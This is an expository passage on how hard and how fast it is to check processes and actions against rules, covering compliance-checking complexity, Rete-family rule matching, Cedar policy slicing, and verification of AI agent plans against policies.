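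The hardness proof for full compliance in the 2022 paper needs only one obligation and no parallel branches. It starts from the coNP-complete problem of deciding whether a formula is a tautology, meaning that it is true for every combination of true and false values for its statements. Colombo Tosatto and colleagues turn the formula into a process. The first task makes all the statements true. Then, for each statement, the process chooses between a task that makes it true and one that makes it false. The only obligation is that the formula must hold at every step. Since the runs cover every combination, they all comply exactly when the formula is a tautology. A fast method for certifying processes could therefore also be used to identify tautologies quickly.

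For example, let the statements be "the file is private", "the file is encrypted" and "the recipient is internal", and let the obligation be that the file is not private, or is encrypted, or has an internal recipient. Seven of the eight runs comply. In the eighth, a private, unencrypted file goes to an outsider, though none of the three choices is a violation by itself. With 60 statements, the process would have 121 tasks but more than a billion billion runs, and perhaps only one would violate the obligation.

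The process and the rule are both simple here. The process is a row of choices, and testing the formula against one state takes almost no time. Colombo Tosatto (2015), in a doctoral thesis also titled *Proving Regulatory Compliance*, draws the same conclusion about the problem in general, that process models and regulations are each tractable alone but not in combination.

A plan with parallel branches can be just as hard to certify even if it contains no choices. Colombo Tosatto and colleagues show this for partial compliance using the problem of finding a route that visits every point on a map exactly once, when only some pairs of points are directly connected. Each point becomes a task in its own parallel branch, so a run can visit the points in any order. For every missing connection, an obligation forbids going directly from one point to the other. A compliant run is therefore a valid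 route, and deciding whether such a route exists is NP-complete.

### Processes that are easier to certify

Checking every run is sometimes fast enough. Governatori's compliance checker, Regorous, generates the runs one by one and uses SPINdle, the prover from the Pac-Man experiments, to work out which obligations apply after each task. Governatori tested it with a company subject to the telecommunications code, whose section on complaints became 176 rules. The largest of the six final process models had 41 tasks and 12 decision points, and Regorous checked it in about 40 seconds on a laptop. It also found violations in the company's existing processes that the business analysts had not known about. Forty seconds is fast enough for designing a process but far too slow for an inline check.

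Larger models are easier to check by working on the structure of the process instead of its runs. Suppose a rule requires every run to notify the customer at some point. In *Algorithms for Basic Compliance Problems*, Colombo Tosatto, El Kharbili and colleagues check this by deleting every task that notifies the customer. The algorithm also deletes any sequence or set of parallel branches that loses a necessary part, because it can no longer be completed, but keeps a choice as long as one alternative remains. If nothing is left, every run notifies the customer and the process is fully compliant. This takes linear time. A related algorithm for a single maintenance obligation that is always in force takes quadratic time.

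The 2019 method for parallel branches also handles triggers and deadlines. It first splits the model into versions, one for each combination of choices, so that only sequences and parallel branches remain. Then it looks for the pattern of a violation, such as a trigger followed by a deadline without the required event in between. It checks a few tasks at a time against the order the model imposes, so it never has to list the interleavings.

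Colombo Tosatto and colleagues tested this on ten artificial models. The largest had about 10<sup>107</sup> runs, and the method checked it in 132 milliseconds after splitting it into 256 versions. Regorous took 23 seconds on a model with 252 runs and 47 seconds on one with 63,504. On each of the other eight, the researchers stopped it after ten minutes without a result.

The number of versions still grows exponentially with the number of choices, so 30 yes-or-no choices in a row would produce about a billion. A later method, presented in *Business Process Full Compliance with Respect to a Set of Conditional Obligation* (Colombo Tosatto, Governatori and Van Beest, 2020), takes polynomial time even with many choices and many conditional obligations. It treats the model as a tree of nested blocks, evaluates the individual tasks, and combines the results block by block up to the whole process.

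The main restriction in both methods is that conditions must be simple, so that a single task can settle whether a condition holds. If a trigger is "private and unencrypted", two tasks may each make one part true and a third may undo one of those parts, so the order matters again. The 2019 method also excludes compensation, which many contracts need, such as the duty to pay interest on a late invoice.

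Finally, the process can't have loops, and its blocks must be properly nested. The nesting requirement is fairly mild. According to figures Colombo Tosatto and colleagues cite, 406 of 604 SAP models are already properly nested, and another 78 can be converted into properly nested equivalents. The ban on compound conditions seems more serious for an insurer, whose privacy rules will often depend on a combination of file type, recipient and customer consent.

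### Plans made by AI agents

A company can certify a process once and rely on the result every time it uses the process, provided that people and software follow the model. But the proof covers only one version of the model and the rules. López and Hildebrandt (2024), in *Three Decades of Formal Methods in Business Process Compliance*, reviewed 46 studies published up to 2017 and found that most did not consider changes in the law. Most of the frameworks also relied on people to translate the regulations.

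An AI agent may write a new plan for every request, so the time spent certifying it adds to the latency. *Soteria* (2026) describes a system that checks, before the plan starts, that every tool call meets the tool's preconditions, that the plan can't get stuck, and that every possible run satisfies the policies. For each point in the plan, the system computes a formula that covers all the values the plan's variables could have there, so one logical test can cover many runs. These formulas can still be hard to check in the worst case.

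*Agentproof* (2026) verifies workflows that developers have already laid out as graphs, and takes less than a second for graphs with up to 5,000 nodes. It is this fast because it checks narrower properties, such as whether the agent can reach a destructive tool or must get human review between two sensitive actions. To check these, a verifier can treat all runs that reach the same node with the same review status as one. Missing human approvals and dead-end nodes were common in the 18 workflows the researchers examined. The method does not verify the meaning of what the language model writes, so it could confirm that somebody reviews the insurer's email but not that the email discloses too much.

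But many agents don't have a fixed workflow and decide each step after seeing the result of the last. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, points out that static analysis can't verify plans made this way. The survey also found no study that used model checking, which systematically explores the states a system can reach, on realistic long tasks with perhaps hundreds of actions. One alternative is to give the agent less freedom. *PolicyGuide* (2026) turns policy documents into a workflow for the agent to follow. Its path for cancelling a flight includes checks on the booking's status and the reason for cancelling, a confirmation, an authorisation, and a check of the result afterwards.

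### Compliant steps into a dead end

If the agent instead checks each step as it goes, the number of tests doesn't depend on how many runs are possible. The insurer's process has 17 tasks and 100 obligations, so each claim needs at most about 1,700 tests. But an agent that has obeyed every rule so far can still reach a point where every option breaks a rule.

Suppose a customer asks an insurer for a copy of a file, and one rule requires the insurer to send it within 30 days. Another rule forbids releasing a file during a fraud investigation. On day 25, the agent opens an investigation that will take at least ten days. No rule forbids opening it, so the checker allows the action. The agent must then either send the file and break the second rule, or wait and miss the deadline.

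Testing the rules separately wouldn't reveal the problem on day 25. *Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo, De Masellis and colleagues, 2020) uses a standard scheme that distinguishes temporary from permanent violations. Under this scheme, the duty to send the file would count as temporarily violated, since the agent could still send it, and the ban would count as temporarily satisfied. Only checking both rules together can reveal that a violation has become unavoidable. *LTLf and LDLf Monitoring* (2014) calls this early detection, and *Monitoring Hybrid Process Specifications with Conflict Management* (2021) extends it to several process models that apply at the same time.

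Even early detection on day 25 is too late if the agent has already opened the investigation. To prevent the violation, the checker would have to determine before each step whether that step leaves at least one compliant way to finish. This is the partial compliance problem again, starting from the current position, and with several obligations it is NP-complete even when all their conditions are simple. A shield, which uses a model of the environment to block actions that lead to later violations, has to look ahead in this way. It also has to allow for other people's choices, because the insurer can't rely on a compliant way to finish that depends on the customer withdrawing the request.

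## How do business-rule engines match thousands of rules without re-testing each one?

A checker that follows the insurer's claims process step by step tests every obligation again after every task. Most of these tests repeat an earlier result, since one task changes only a few facts. Programmers faced the same problem in the 1970s, when they wrote expert systems that stored a specialist's knowledge as if-then rules. Their solution survives in rule engines such as Drools, which are used for tasks such as assessing mortgage applications and checking whether market trades are legal.

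A business-rule engine is a production system. It has a set of if-then rules, called productions, and a store of facts, called working memory. It runs in a cycle. First it finds every rule whose conditions the current facts satisfy, a step called matching. Then it picks one of these rules and carries out its actions, which may add, change or delete facts, and the cycle repeats. Forgy (1982) notes in *Rete* that some of these systems spent more than nine-tenths of their running time on matching. A production system can check proposed actions if each one enters working memory as a fact and the rules' actions are verdicts such as "block".

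### The cost of starting again

A condition describes one fact and may contain variables. A rule with three conditions needs three facts that fit together, such as a request for a file, a record of the file's owner, and a note that this owner has withdrawn consent. The simplest matcher tries every combination of facts in every cycle. *The Rete Algorithm*, a page from the manual of the rule engine Jess, estimates this work to be on the order of *R* × *F*<sup>*P*</sup>, where *R* is the number of rules, *F* the number of facts and *P* the average number of conditions per rule. With 1,000 rules, 100 facts and three conditions per rule, that is a billion combinations. At a microsecond each, one cycle takes almost 17 minutes. A fourth condition in every rule would raise this to 28 hours.

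Early improvements reduced the number of rules to examine. In one scheme that Forgy describes, the matcher keeps a count of the facts that currently fit each condition. It updates the counts when a fact arrives or disappears, and examines only the rules whose conditions all have nonzero counts. But it still has to search for facts that together satisfy each remaining rule, and it repeats that search in every cycle.

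### How Rete works

Charles Forgy first described the Rete algorithm (the name is Latin for "net") in a working paper in 1974 and developed it further in a 1979 thesis and the 1982 article. It stores the results of matching and updates them whenever a fact changes. To do this, it compiles the conditions of all the rules into a network. Three rules for the insurer show how the network works:

```
Consent:        request(file), owner(file, customer), withdrew(customer)      =>  block
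Investigation:  request(file), owner(file, customer), investigated(customer)  =>  block
Complaint:      request(file), owner(file, customer), complained(customer)    =>  ask a supervisor
```

All three begin with the same two conditions, so they can share part of the network:

```
request --+
          +-- same file? -- stored pairs --+-- same customer? -- withdrew      =>  Consent
owner   --+                                +-- same customer? -- investigated  =>  Investigation

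+-- same customer? -- complained    =>  Complaint
```

A new fact first goes through tests that involve only that fact, such as whether it is a request. Each condition has a list of the facts that have passed its tests. Joins then combine items from two lists if the items agree on a shared variable. The first join here pairs each request with the ownership record for the same file. The network stores these pairs as partial matches, and each later join compares the partial matches so far with one more list. Any combination that passes the last join satisfies the rule.

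Suppose working memory holds 100 facts: 10 pending requests, 50 ownership records (one file per customer), 20 withdrawals of consent, 10 fraud investigations and 10 complaints. The twentieth withdrawal has just arrived. Rete applies five single-fact tests to it, one for each kind of fact, and then compares it with the ten stored request-owner pairs, for a total of 15 tests. It does no further work for the investigation and complaint rules, because the change can't affect them.

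A matcher without a memory would start again. Trying every combination of three facts for three rules takes 3 × 100<sup>3</sup> = 3 million attempts. A more sensible search would go through the 100 facts once to find requests, once for each of the ten files to find its owner, and once for each of the ten customers to find their status. This takes 2,100 tests per rule, or 6,300 in total.

The more common change for a checker is a newly proposed action. When the agent asks to send another file, Rete makes five single-fact tests, compares the request with the 50 ownership records, then compares the one resulting pair with the 40 withdrawals, investigations and complaints.

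| Method | Tests after a new withdrawal | Tests after a new request |
|---|---|---|
| Every combination of three facts | 3,000,000 | 3,090,903 |
| Search from the start, one condition at a time | 6,300 | 6,969 |
| Rete | 15 | 95 |

If the three rules shared no tests or joins, the new request would take 199 tests instead of 95. Real rule sets usually gain less from sharing. Tambe, Newell and Rosenbloom (1990), in *The Problem of Expensive Chunks and its Solution by Restricting Expressiveness*, cite measurements in which sharing reduced the work by a factor of only 1.1 to 1.6. Most of the saving in this example comes from storing earlier results.

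Deletions go through the network the same way as additions, except that they remove stored matches. When a fact changes, Rete deletes the old version and adds the new one. Rete also handles conditions that require something to be absent, which are common in compliance rules. If a rule blocks a file that no supervisor has approved, the network stores the number of matching approvals with each partial match and passes the match on only while that number is zero.

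### Where stored matches stop helping

The stored matches can take up a lot of memory. A rule against splitting payments might apply when three payments by one customer together exceed a reporting limit. The engine can't test the total until it has all three payments, so it has to store every pair. A customer with 1,000 payments has 499,500 pairs, and the engine must compare each new payment with all of them. In the worst case, according to Forgy's analysis, the number of stored matches grows as *F*<sup>*P*</sup>, the same growth that makes the simplest matcher so slow.

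Rete also depends on facts changing slowly. Forgy advises against it if most of the data changes in each cycle, and LispWorks' *Forward Chaining Algorithm*, from another engine's manual, describes slow change as a tacit assumption of the method. In the insurer's example, replacing all 100 facts between two decisions would require 100 deletions and 100 additions, roughly twice the work of adding 100 facts to an empty network.

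Forgy found that the time for one cycle grows logarithmically with the number of rules in the best case and linearly in the worst. For years, practice seemed closer to the best case, because studies of systems with about 100 to 1,000 rules found that a change usually affected only 20 to 30 of them. Systems that learned their own rules later showed that a change could affect far more.

### When more rules make a system slower

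PRODIGY was a problem solver that learned rules from its successes and failures to guide later searches. Good rules led it to a solution in fewer steps, but it had to test at every step whether each rule applied. *Acquiring effective search control rules* (Minton, Carbonell and colleagues, 1987) states that a rule improves performance only if applying it saves more computation in total than is spent testing whether it applies. Learning rules that don't meet this condition can slow a system down, which researchers call the utility problem.

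Steven Minton's remedy was to have PRODIGY monitor each learned rule and discard it if it took more time to evaluate than it seemed to save. According to Zito-Wolf's (1991) *Book Review* of Minton's book on the system, PRODIGY typically kept only about 20 per cent of the rules it generated, and ran two to three times as fast with them as without any. The insurer can't use this remedy because a privacy rule, unlike a rule learned only to save time, still applies however long it takes to check.

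A single rule can slow down matching. Tambe and colleagues studied Soar, a system intended to show general intelligence, which turns the results of its problem solving into new rules called chunks. In a magic-square puzzle, learning five chunks cut the number of actions by a factor of 6.6, but each action took about 25 times as long, so the total matching time was four times as long as before. But in a task about syllogisms, learning ten chunks made matching about ten times faster overall. Tambe and colleagues found only four harmful cases among several dozen tasks in the project's history.

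The slow chunks had conditions that many facts could satisfy. Suppose a customer has ten policies, each policy has ten claims, and each claim has ten documents. A rule that matches a policy, one of its claims and one of that claim's documents has 1,000 combinations to consider. If the facts instead identify the current policy, claim and document, there is only one. With *B* choices at each of *D* conditions, there are at least *B*<sup>*D*</sup> partial matches. Tambe and colleagues point out that such conditions can describe any network of connected points, which the matcher then has to find among the facts. This makes matching even a single rule NP-hard.

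Rearranging the conditions helps somewhat, since a condition that few facts satisfy can rule out many combinations early. An optimal order made the slow tasks two to three times faster per action, but finding it could take up to an hour for one rule. Tambe and colleagues therefore restricted the rule language so that it could not express the troublesome conditions, which puts a linear bound on the work needed to match a learned rule. However, programmers then have to describe some tasks less directly. This seems worthwhile for a compliance team, which can usually rewrite "any document of any claim" as "the document in this request".

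### A hundred thousand cheap rules

Even when each rule is restricted, a system can still slow down if it has very many rules. Doorenbos (1995) tested this in *Production Matching for Large Learning Systems*, using seven systems built in Soar for tasks such as assembling circuit boards, routing messages and scheduling work in a windscreen factory. Each started with between 48 and 1,953 rules and learned more than 100,000 others.

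Rete slowed down linearly in all seven systems as rules were added. A system's behaviour changes as it learns, so the slowdown might have come from different facts instead of more rules. To check, Doorenbos recorded the last 100,000 changes to each system's working memory and replayed them with different numbers of rules. Matching still took about ten times as long with 100,000 rules as with 10,000.

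This happened because each change affected far more rules than in the earlier, smaller systems. With 100,000 rules, an average change added or deleted a fact that matched at least one condition in about 10,000 of them. Rete had to do some work for these rules even if their other conditions could not be met.

An insurer that handles claims for 10,000 client companies could have the same problem. Suppose each client's contract adds a rule with two conditions: the request concerns that client, and the file is going abroad. When a file is about to go abroad, plain Rete activates the joins for all 10,000 rules, even if the request concerns only one client and the other 9,999 joins have nothing to compare that fact with.

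Doorenbos's solution is called unlinking. A join can't produce a match while one of its two lists is empty, so the algorithm disconnects it from the other list until something arrives in the empty one. In the example, the fact that a file is going abroad is no longer sent to the 9,999 joins with no current request. This can't cause a miss (a violation that the checker allows), because every skipped comparison would have failed. The algorithm must never disconnect a join from both lists at once, because the join could then fail to receive the facts that complete a match. The two kinds of unlinking can therefore interfere with each other, but *Combining Left and Right Unlinking*, also by Doorenbos, proves that one way of combining them minimizes this interference and finds that it is very small in practice.

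With 100,000 rules, the improved algorithm, Rete/UL, was about 100 times as fast as Rete. It eliminated the linear slowdown in six of the seven systems and greatly reduced it in the seventh. Doorenbos let one system learn more than a million rules, and its matching time didn't rise significantly.

These results are strong evidence that the number of rules need not determine how long a check takes. In the worst case, though, one badly written rule can still take exponential time. All seven systems ran in Soar, and rules that a program learns from solved problems may overlap differently from rules that lawyers write. Unlinking helps most when most rules lack at least one necessary fact at any moment. That seems likely for contracts with separate clients, but less likely for general privacy rules that cover every email.

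### What Drools uses now

Drools, an open-source engine, used an object-oriented version of Rete before it switched to an algorithm called Phreak. JBoss (2013), the software group that developed Drools at the time, announced Phreak as a successor that builds on this version and credited Rete/UL as one of its inspirations. Drools switched because Rete is eager, meaning it works out all the partial matches for all the rules as soon as a fact changes. According to JBoss, much of this work is wasted in a large system because it never leads to a rule firing.

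Phreak delays evaluating a rule until every node in the rule's network has input, according to Apache KIE's current documentation, *Drools rule engine*. The engine queues changes and keeps one bit for each node to show whether it has any input. When all the bits are on, the engine schedules the rule for evaluation. It then processes the queued changes as a batch, passing a whole set of results from one join to the next instead of one result at a time. Phreak's developers describe it as more scalable than Rete and faster in large systems.

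A checker gains less from this delay than some other programs do. An engine that looks for a customer's best offer may be able to stop after its most important rule fires, but a checker has to evaluate every applicable rule before it allows an action. It can still skip a rule when a fact the rule needs is missing. Some conditions instead require a fact to be absent, and Phreak normally keeps the bit for such a condition on, because a missing approval may be what makes the rule apply.

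Drools can also work without most of its stored matches. In a stateless session, the engine discards all its facts after each use, and Apache KIE recommends this for tasks such as checking whether someone is eligible for a mortgage. Within such a session, an option called sequential mode evaluates the rules once, in a fixed order, and turns off most of the network's memory. This may be faster, but the engine ignores any changes the rules make to the facts, so sequential mode is unsuitable when one rule's condition depends on another rule's conclusion. For checking whether market trades are legal, Apache KIE suggests a stateful session, which keeps its facts between uses.

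### Matching for an agent that acts

An agent's proposed action is always new, so the engine can't have stored any match that includes it, but it can match the rest of the rule in advance. The insurer's three rules put the request first, so the engine looks up the owner and the customer's status after each request arrives. If the request came last, the engine could combine ownership records with withdrawals, investigations and complaints beforehand, and would already have a list of the files that need blocking or a supervisor's attention.

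With the same numbers as before, a new request would take 45 tests instead of 95, made up of five single-fact tests and 40 comparisons with the stored list. But a new withdrawal would take 65 tests instead of 15, because the engine would have to find the customer's file among 50 ownership records and compare it with the ten pending requests. The two arrangements take the same number of tests if there is one withdrawal for every request. If the agent makes 100 requests per withdrawal, preparing the list reduces the total from 9,515 tests to 4,565, even though the rules no longer share a join.

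Incremental matching therefore suits agents that make many decisions while the relevant facts stay the same. Consent records, file labels, lists of approved recipients and the project context for coding agents usually change slowly. The text of each email is different, so a rule that depends on its meaning needs a fresh judgement even if the engine has stored results for the rule's other conditions.

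The facts also have to be in the engine's memory already, so every system that holds consent records or approvals must send the engine each change. If a withdrawal of consent arrives late, the engine will approve the email based on an outdated fact. The insurer can avoid this by fetching the record for every email, but each fetch would take the 20 milliseconds assumed earlier, which is longer than the roughly 7 milliseconds that Rete saves at a microsecond per test.

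## When can rules be skipped without missing a violation?

Rete saves work by storing earlier results. A checker can save more by setting most rules aside before it tests anything. For example, a ban on sending medical records abroad is irrelevant to an agent booking a meeting room. It is difficult to determine this correctly every time without evaluating the ban.

Let *R* be the full set of rules, *a* a proposed action together with the known facts about it, and *V*(*R*, *a*) the verdict from testing every rule in *R*. A pruning method picks a subset *S*(*a*) of the rules and tests only those. The pruning is sound if

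$$V(S(a), a) = V(R, a) \quad \text{for every } a$$

The simplest way to avoid missing a violation is to skip only rules that don't apply to the action, which works whenever the verdict depends only on the rules that do. A checker can also skip applicable rules once it finds a violation of a prohibition that nothing can override, because the remaining rules can't change the verdict.

### Selecting rules by who and what

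Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024), in *Cedar*, present a language for rules about who may do what in an application. Amazon Web Services developed it, uses it in its own products and has released it as open source. Each policy either permits or forbids something. Its scope can name a principal (who acts), an action and a resource (what they act on), and further conditions may follow. The insurer might write:

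```
forbid (
  principal in Team::"claims",
  action == Action::"SendFile",
  resource in Folder::"medical")
unless { resource.consented };
```

This stops anyone in the claims team from sending a file in the medical folder unless the customer has consented. Cedar allows a request if it satisfies at least one permitting policy and no forbidding one.

Cedar can find the relevant policies quickly by filing each one under a key made of the principal and the resource in its scope, with "any" where the scope names none. The policy above has the key (claims team, medical folder). Suppose an agent in the claims team, which is part of the staff team, asks to send file 17. The file is in the medical folder, which is inside the customer folder. The key of an applicable policy must have the agent, one of the two teams or "any" as its principal, and the file, one of the two folders or "any" as its resource.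 That makes 4 × 4 = 16 possible keys. The checker looks up all 16 and evaluates only the policies it finds, which Cutler and colleagues call a slice. This request takes 16 lookups regardless of how many policies the company has.

Slicing is sound because Cedar joins a policy's scope and conditions with "and". If a policy's key is not among the 16, its scope names a team the agent doesn't belong to or a folder that doesn't contain the file. The scope is therefore false, which makes the whole policy false regardless of its conditions.

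The key leaves out the action, so the slice also includes policies about reading or deleting file 17. Evaluating them wastes a little time but can't change the verdict. The number of lookups can still grow with the size of the organisation. If an agent in 30 teams requests a file inside 30 folders, the check needs 32 × 32 = 1,024 lookups.

Cutler and colleagues proved in Lean, a programming language whose proofs a computer can check, that a request cannot satisfy any policy outside its slice. The proof covers a compact model of Cedar, while the production version is a separate program written in Rust. According to *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024), the developers run millions of randomly generated inputs through both every day and look for differences. They have found six bugs this way in the code that makes the decisions. These tests are good evidence that the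 Rust program behaves like the model, but they don't prove it.

Slicing also relies on the recorded facts. If nobody has recorded that the agent joined the claims team, the index will skip the ban. But checking every policy would give the same wrong verdict, because the ban would appear not to apply. Sound pruning adds no errors beyond those of exhaustive checking.

### What slicing saved

Cutler and colleagues measured the effect of slicing on two example applications, modelled on Google Drive and GitHub, and wrote the rules for each in two ways. The default version has a handful of general policies, such as one that lets people read any document they have permission to view, and stores each person's permissions as data. These policies don't name a specific principal or resource, so slicing selects all of them for every request and doesn't help.

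The other version uses templates, which are policies with blanks for the principal and the resource. Each permission becomes a separate policy, such as "Ana may view document 12". The researchers gave each possible pair of principal and resource a 5 per cent chance of getting a policy, so 50 users and 50 documents alone would produce about 125 policies. With this version, slicing made decisions 10 to 18 times faster on average.

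Most of this gain only offsets the slowdown from using templates. Compared with the default version, templates with slicing were about 18 per cent faster for the GitHub example and about 94 per cent slower for the Drive example. An organisation that can express its permissions as a few general rules plus data may therefore not need an index. An index is more useful when the rules differ in substance, like the contracts the insurer negotiated separately with each client.

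General rules are fast to check only if the data they use is easy to look up. Cutler and colleagues also wrote the Drive example in Rego, a policy language based on Datalog. As the numbers of users, groups, documents and folders each grew from 5 to 50, the median decision time rose from 76 to 676 microseconds in Rego, but only from 4 to 5 in Cedar. The Rego version searches through the groups at every request, while Cedar receives a ready-made list of the groups each user belongs to. Cutler and colleagues note that preparing such a list for Rego would greatly improve its scaling. All these times exclude loading the data, so they cover only part of the insurer's wait.

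### Skipping a permission or a prohibition

A faulty or deliberately rough index can leave out a rule that applies. Cedar denies any request that no policy permits, so leaving out a permission can only turn "allow" into "deny". This produces a false alarm in which the agent can't send a file it was entitled to send, and somebody will probably complain. If the index leaves out a prohibition, the decision can only change from "deny" to "allow". This is a missed violation, and it may well go unnoticed.

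Like prohibitions, rules that require a person's approval can't safely be skipped. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (Raghav, Pandi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system developed at SuperAgentX AI for governing AI agents in companies. If one policy allows an action and another requires approval for it, the approval requirement takes precedence, so a checker that skipped it would let the action go ahead without review.

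Errors in the rules can have the same effect as a bad index. Disselkoen and colleagues explain that Cedar ignores a policy if its evaluation fails, for instance because it refers to an attribute that the file doesn't have. Yelisetty, Sural and Nagarakatte (2026) give this behaviour as one reason why ARCADE, their system for adding Cedar policies to existing databases, never fails open. This reasoning holds for a faulty permission, but if Cedar ignores a faulty prohibition, any permission that covers the request will let it through. ARCADE's protection against faulty prohibitions comes from Cedar's validator, which it runs before accepting a policy. The validator can catch most such faults by comparing each policy with a description of the application's data.

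A checker can use an index to find the relevant permissions and still test every prohibition. For a company with 10,000 permissions and 200 prohibitions, testing all the prohibitions at a microsecond each would take 0.2 milliseconds per action. A fault in the index could then cause the checker to refuse permitted actions, but not to miss a violation.

### How the time grows with the number of rules

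Four systems show how different ways of finding rules scale. The version of UPA that Raghav and colleagues tested checks its policies one by one. When the matching policy came last, the median decision time rose from 0.06 milliseconds with 10 policies to 17.2 milliseconds with 5,000. That is 3 to 6 microseconds per policy at every size tested, as expected from a plain scan. The 95th percentile with 5,000 policies was 108 milliseconds, but they timed only 100 requests at each size, so that figure depends on a few slow decisions.

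ARCADE works with the databases MySQL and PostgreSQL. When the database's own permissions refuse a request, ARCADE sends it to a separate Cedar server. A decision took about 0.48 milliseconds with one policy and about 1.6 milliseconds with anything from 10 to 10,000. Yelisetty and colleagues attribute the initial increase to the overhead of Cedar's index, and the steady time after that to the index's fast lookups. They don't say how many of the 10,000 policies concerned the request, which matters because the index can skip only the policies that don't concern it.

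*ProcRoute* (Sagayam, 2026) describes software that controls which programs on a laptop may reach a company's internal network. Each permission covers a block of network addresses that share the same first few bits, and a prefix tree stores these blocks. A lookup follows the destination address down the tree bit by bit, so an ordinary 32-bit address takes at most 32 steps however many blocks there are. Opening a connection took 22.9 microseconds without any check, 25.5 with 4 blocks and 28.7 with 4,096, so most of the time went to the operating system's own work.

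*EMICRO* (Putra, Bajaber and colleagues, 2026) checks requests that pass between the many small services of a large web application. Its policies describe the paths a request may take, for example that it must pass through the public gateway before it reaches the storage service. A compiler merges all the policies into one automaton, a table that gives a new state or a refusal for each pair of current state and next service. Each check is then a single lookup, which took about 1 microsecond with 50 million policies in a 100-megabyte table.

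| System | How it finds the rules | Number of policies | Time | What the time covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UPA, by Raghav and colleagues | Tests each in turn | 10 to 5,000 | 0.06 to 17.2 ms (95th percentile at 5,000: 108 ms) | One call to the evaluator, inside the same program |
| ARCADE, by Yelisetty and colleagues | Cedar's index | 10 to 10,000 | About 1.6 ms throughout | A decision by a separate server |
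| ProcRoute, by Sagayam | Prefix tree | 4 to 4,096 | 0.026 to 0.029 ms | Opening a network connection, including the check |
| EMICRO, by Putra and colleagues | One automaton | Up to 50 million | About 0.001 ms | One table lookup |

These times don't give a fair ranking of the systems, because the machines, the rules and the work being timed all differ. Matching an address block takes far less work than evaluating a policy with several conditions, and the times cover anything from a single table lookup to a decision by a separate server. It is more informative to compare how each method slows as policies are added. The plain scan slows in proportion to the number of policies, while the other three methods hardly slow at all.

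A checker with a flat line can still receive more requests than it can handle. ARCADE's server made 99 per cent of its decisions in under 15 milliseconds at 1,000 requests per second, but at 1,200 a queue built up and the median delay exceeded a second.

EMICRO's speed also depends on compiling the policies in advance. Merging two automata can take time proportional to the product of their sizes. Compiling 1,000 policies took almost two minutes, even with parallel processes, and Putra and colleagues report no compilation times for larger sets. Their result for 50 million policies therefore shows that a table of that size is fast to use, but not that a compiler could build one from 50 million written policies in a reasonable time.

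### Rules that cover several ranges

A prefix tree works well when each rule covers a range of one quantity, such as an address. The insurer might also have rules that combine several ranges, such as payments of 5,000 to 20,000 euros, made between 6 p.m. and midnight, on policies one to three years old, to a certain block of account numbers. Network engineers face the same problem, which they call packet classification, because firewall rules typically combine ranges of sender addresses, recipient addresses and port numbers.

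If each rule has one range, 1,000 rules have at most 2,000 end points, which divide the scale into at most 2,001 intervals. The checker can store the verdict for each interval in advance and find the right interval by binary search in 11 comparisons. With two ranges per rule, the intervals form a grid of about 4 million cells, and with four, about 16 trillion. Finding the right cell among 16 trillion takes only 44 comparisons, but at one byte per cell the table would fill 16 terabytes.

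Standard bounds from computational geometry express this trade-off for *n* rules with *d* ranges each, where *d* is more than three and no two rules overlap. Ignoring constant factors, one can have either

$$\text{time } \log n \text{ with memory } n^d \qquad \text{or} \qquad \text{time } (\log n)^{d-1} \text{ with memory } n$$

For 1,000 rules with four ranges, the first option takes about 10 steps but needs memory for a trillion entries. The second needs memory for only 1,000 entries but takes about 1,000 steps, which is no better than testing the rules one by one.

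These are worst cases. People tend to reuse the same few ranges, such as office hours or a reporting limit, so many cells have the same verdict and a program can merge them. A checker can also index one or two fields that rule out most of the rules and test the remaining conditions directly, as Cedar does.

Overlapping rules can make an index unsound even when memory is plentiful. A prefix tree of this kind returns only the most specific block that contains an address. If one permission covers a large block for web traffic and another covers a smaller block inside it for remote login, a lookup in the smaller block finds only the second. A program then couldn't open a web page at that address, even though the first permission allows it. ProcRoute has no prohibitions, so this error would only cause a needless refusal, but the same error in a tree of prohibitions would let a violation go undetected.

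ProcRoute avoids the problem by rejecting such overlaps. This is a real restriction. Sagayam cites firewall audits suggesting that 15 to 25 per cent of comparable rule sets contain such overlaps. A second lookup, taking about 40 nanoseconds, could make the restriction unnecessary.

### Rules that no index can skip

A rule with a broad scope is in every slice. "No file may leave the company unencrypted" applies to every principal and every file, so its key is (any, any). If an insurer has 9,500 rules that each concern one client and 500 that concern everyone, and five of the client rules match a given request, the slice has 505 rules instead of 10,000. The insurer can add more clients without slowing the checks, but each new general rule adds work to every check.

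Exceptions are hard to index because the checker may need several rules together. In Cedar, an exception can be an "unless" clause inside the policy it modifies, so an index can't separate the two. In a defeasible rule set, a duty to share a file, a privacy exception to that duty, and a consent exception to the privacy rule are separate rules. The checker would block a permitted disclosure if the index missed the consent rule, and allow a forbidden one if it missed the privacy rule.

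Rules that supply facts to other rules raise a similar problem. One rule may classify any file that mentions a diagnosis as medical, and another may forbid sending medical files abroad. The second rule looks irrelevant until the checker has applied the first. Cedar avoids this because its policies never produce facts for other policies. A checker whose rules can produce such facts would have to select rules again after each new conclusion.

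The index can rarely skip rules whose conditions depend on meaning. The rule against disclosing more than a customer's request calls for applies to every outgoing email, and no field in the email shows whether the text complies. If a language model takes half a second to judge it, skipping 9,500 other rules at a microsecond each saves less than 2 per cent of the total checking time. Filters that select rules by topic for a language model could leave out more, but they only estimate relevance, so they could skip a rule that the action violates.

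Inspecting content can take up most of the checking time even without a language model. Raghav and colleagues tested a plug-in that looks for personal data in text. It took a median of 2.2 seconds, more than 100 times as long as their scan of 5,000 policies, although they caution that start-up effects may have influenced the plug-in measurements.

### Reusing a verdict

A checker can skip even broad rules if it has already judged the same request. ARCADE stores recent decisions, and ProcRoute's network gateway can store each connection's decision for up to five seconds. The gateway checks the first packet of a connection in full and reuses the result for later packets. When connections had four packets each, 75 per cent of packets used a stored decision. With a few long connections, more than 99.99 per cent did.

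A checker can safely reuse a stored decision instead of rechecking the rules only if nothing that could change the decision has changed since. The stored entry has to identify every fact the rules use. If a rule depends on the user's location but the entry records only the user and the file, the checker could reuse a decision made when the user was at the office for a request the same user makes from a café.

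Stored decisions can also become outdated when the rules change. ProcRoute numbers each version of its policies and ignores stored decisions from earlier versions. By default, ARCADE signals every connected database to delete its stored decisions when a policy changes, and cancels the change if any database fails to confirm. An administrator may therefore be unable to add an urgent prohibition while one database is offline.

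### Removing rules before deployment

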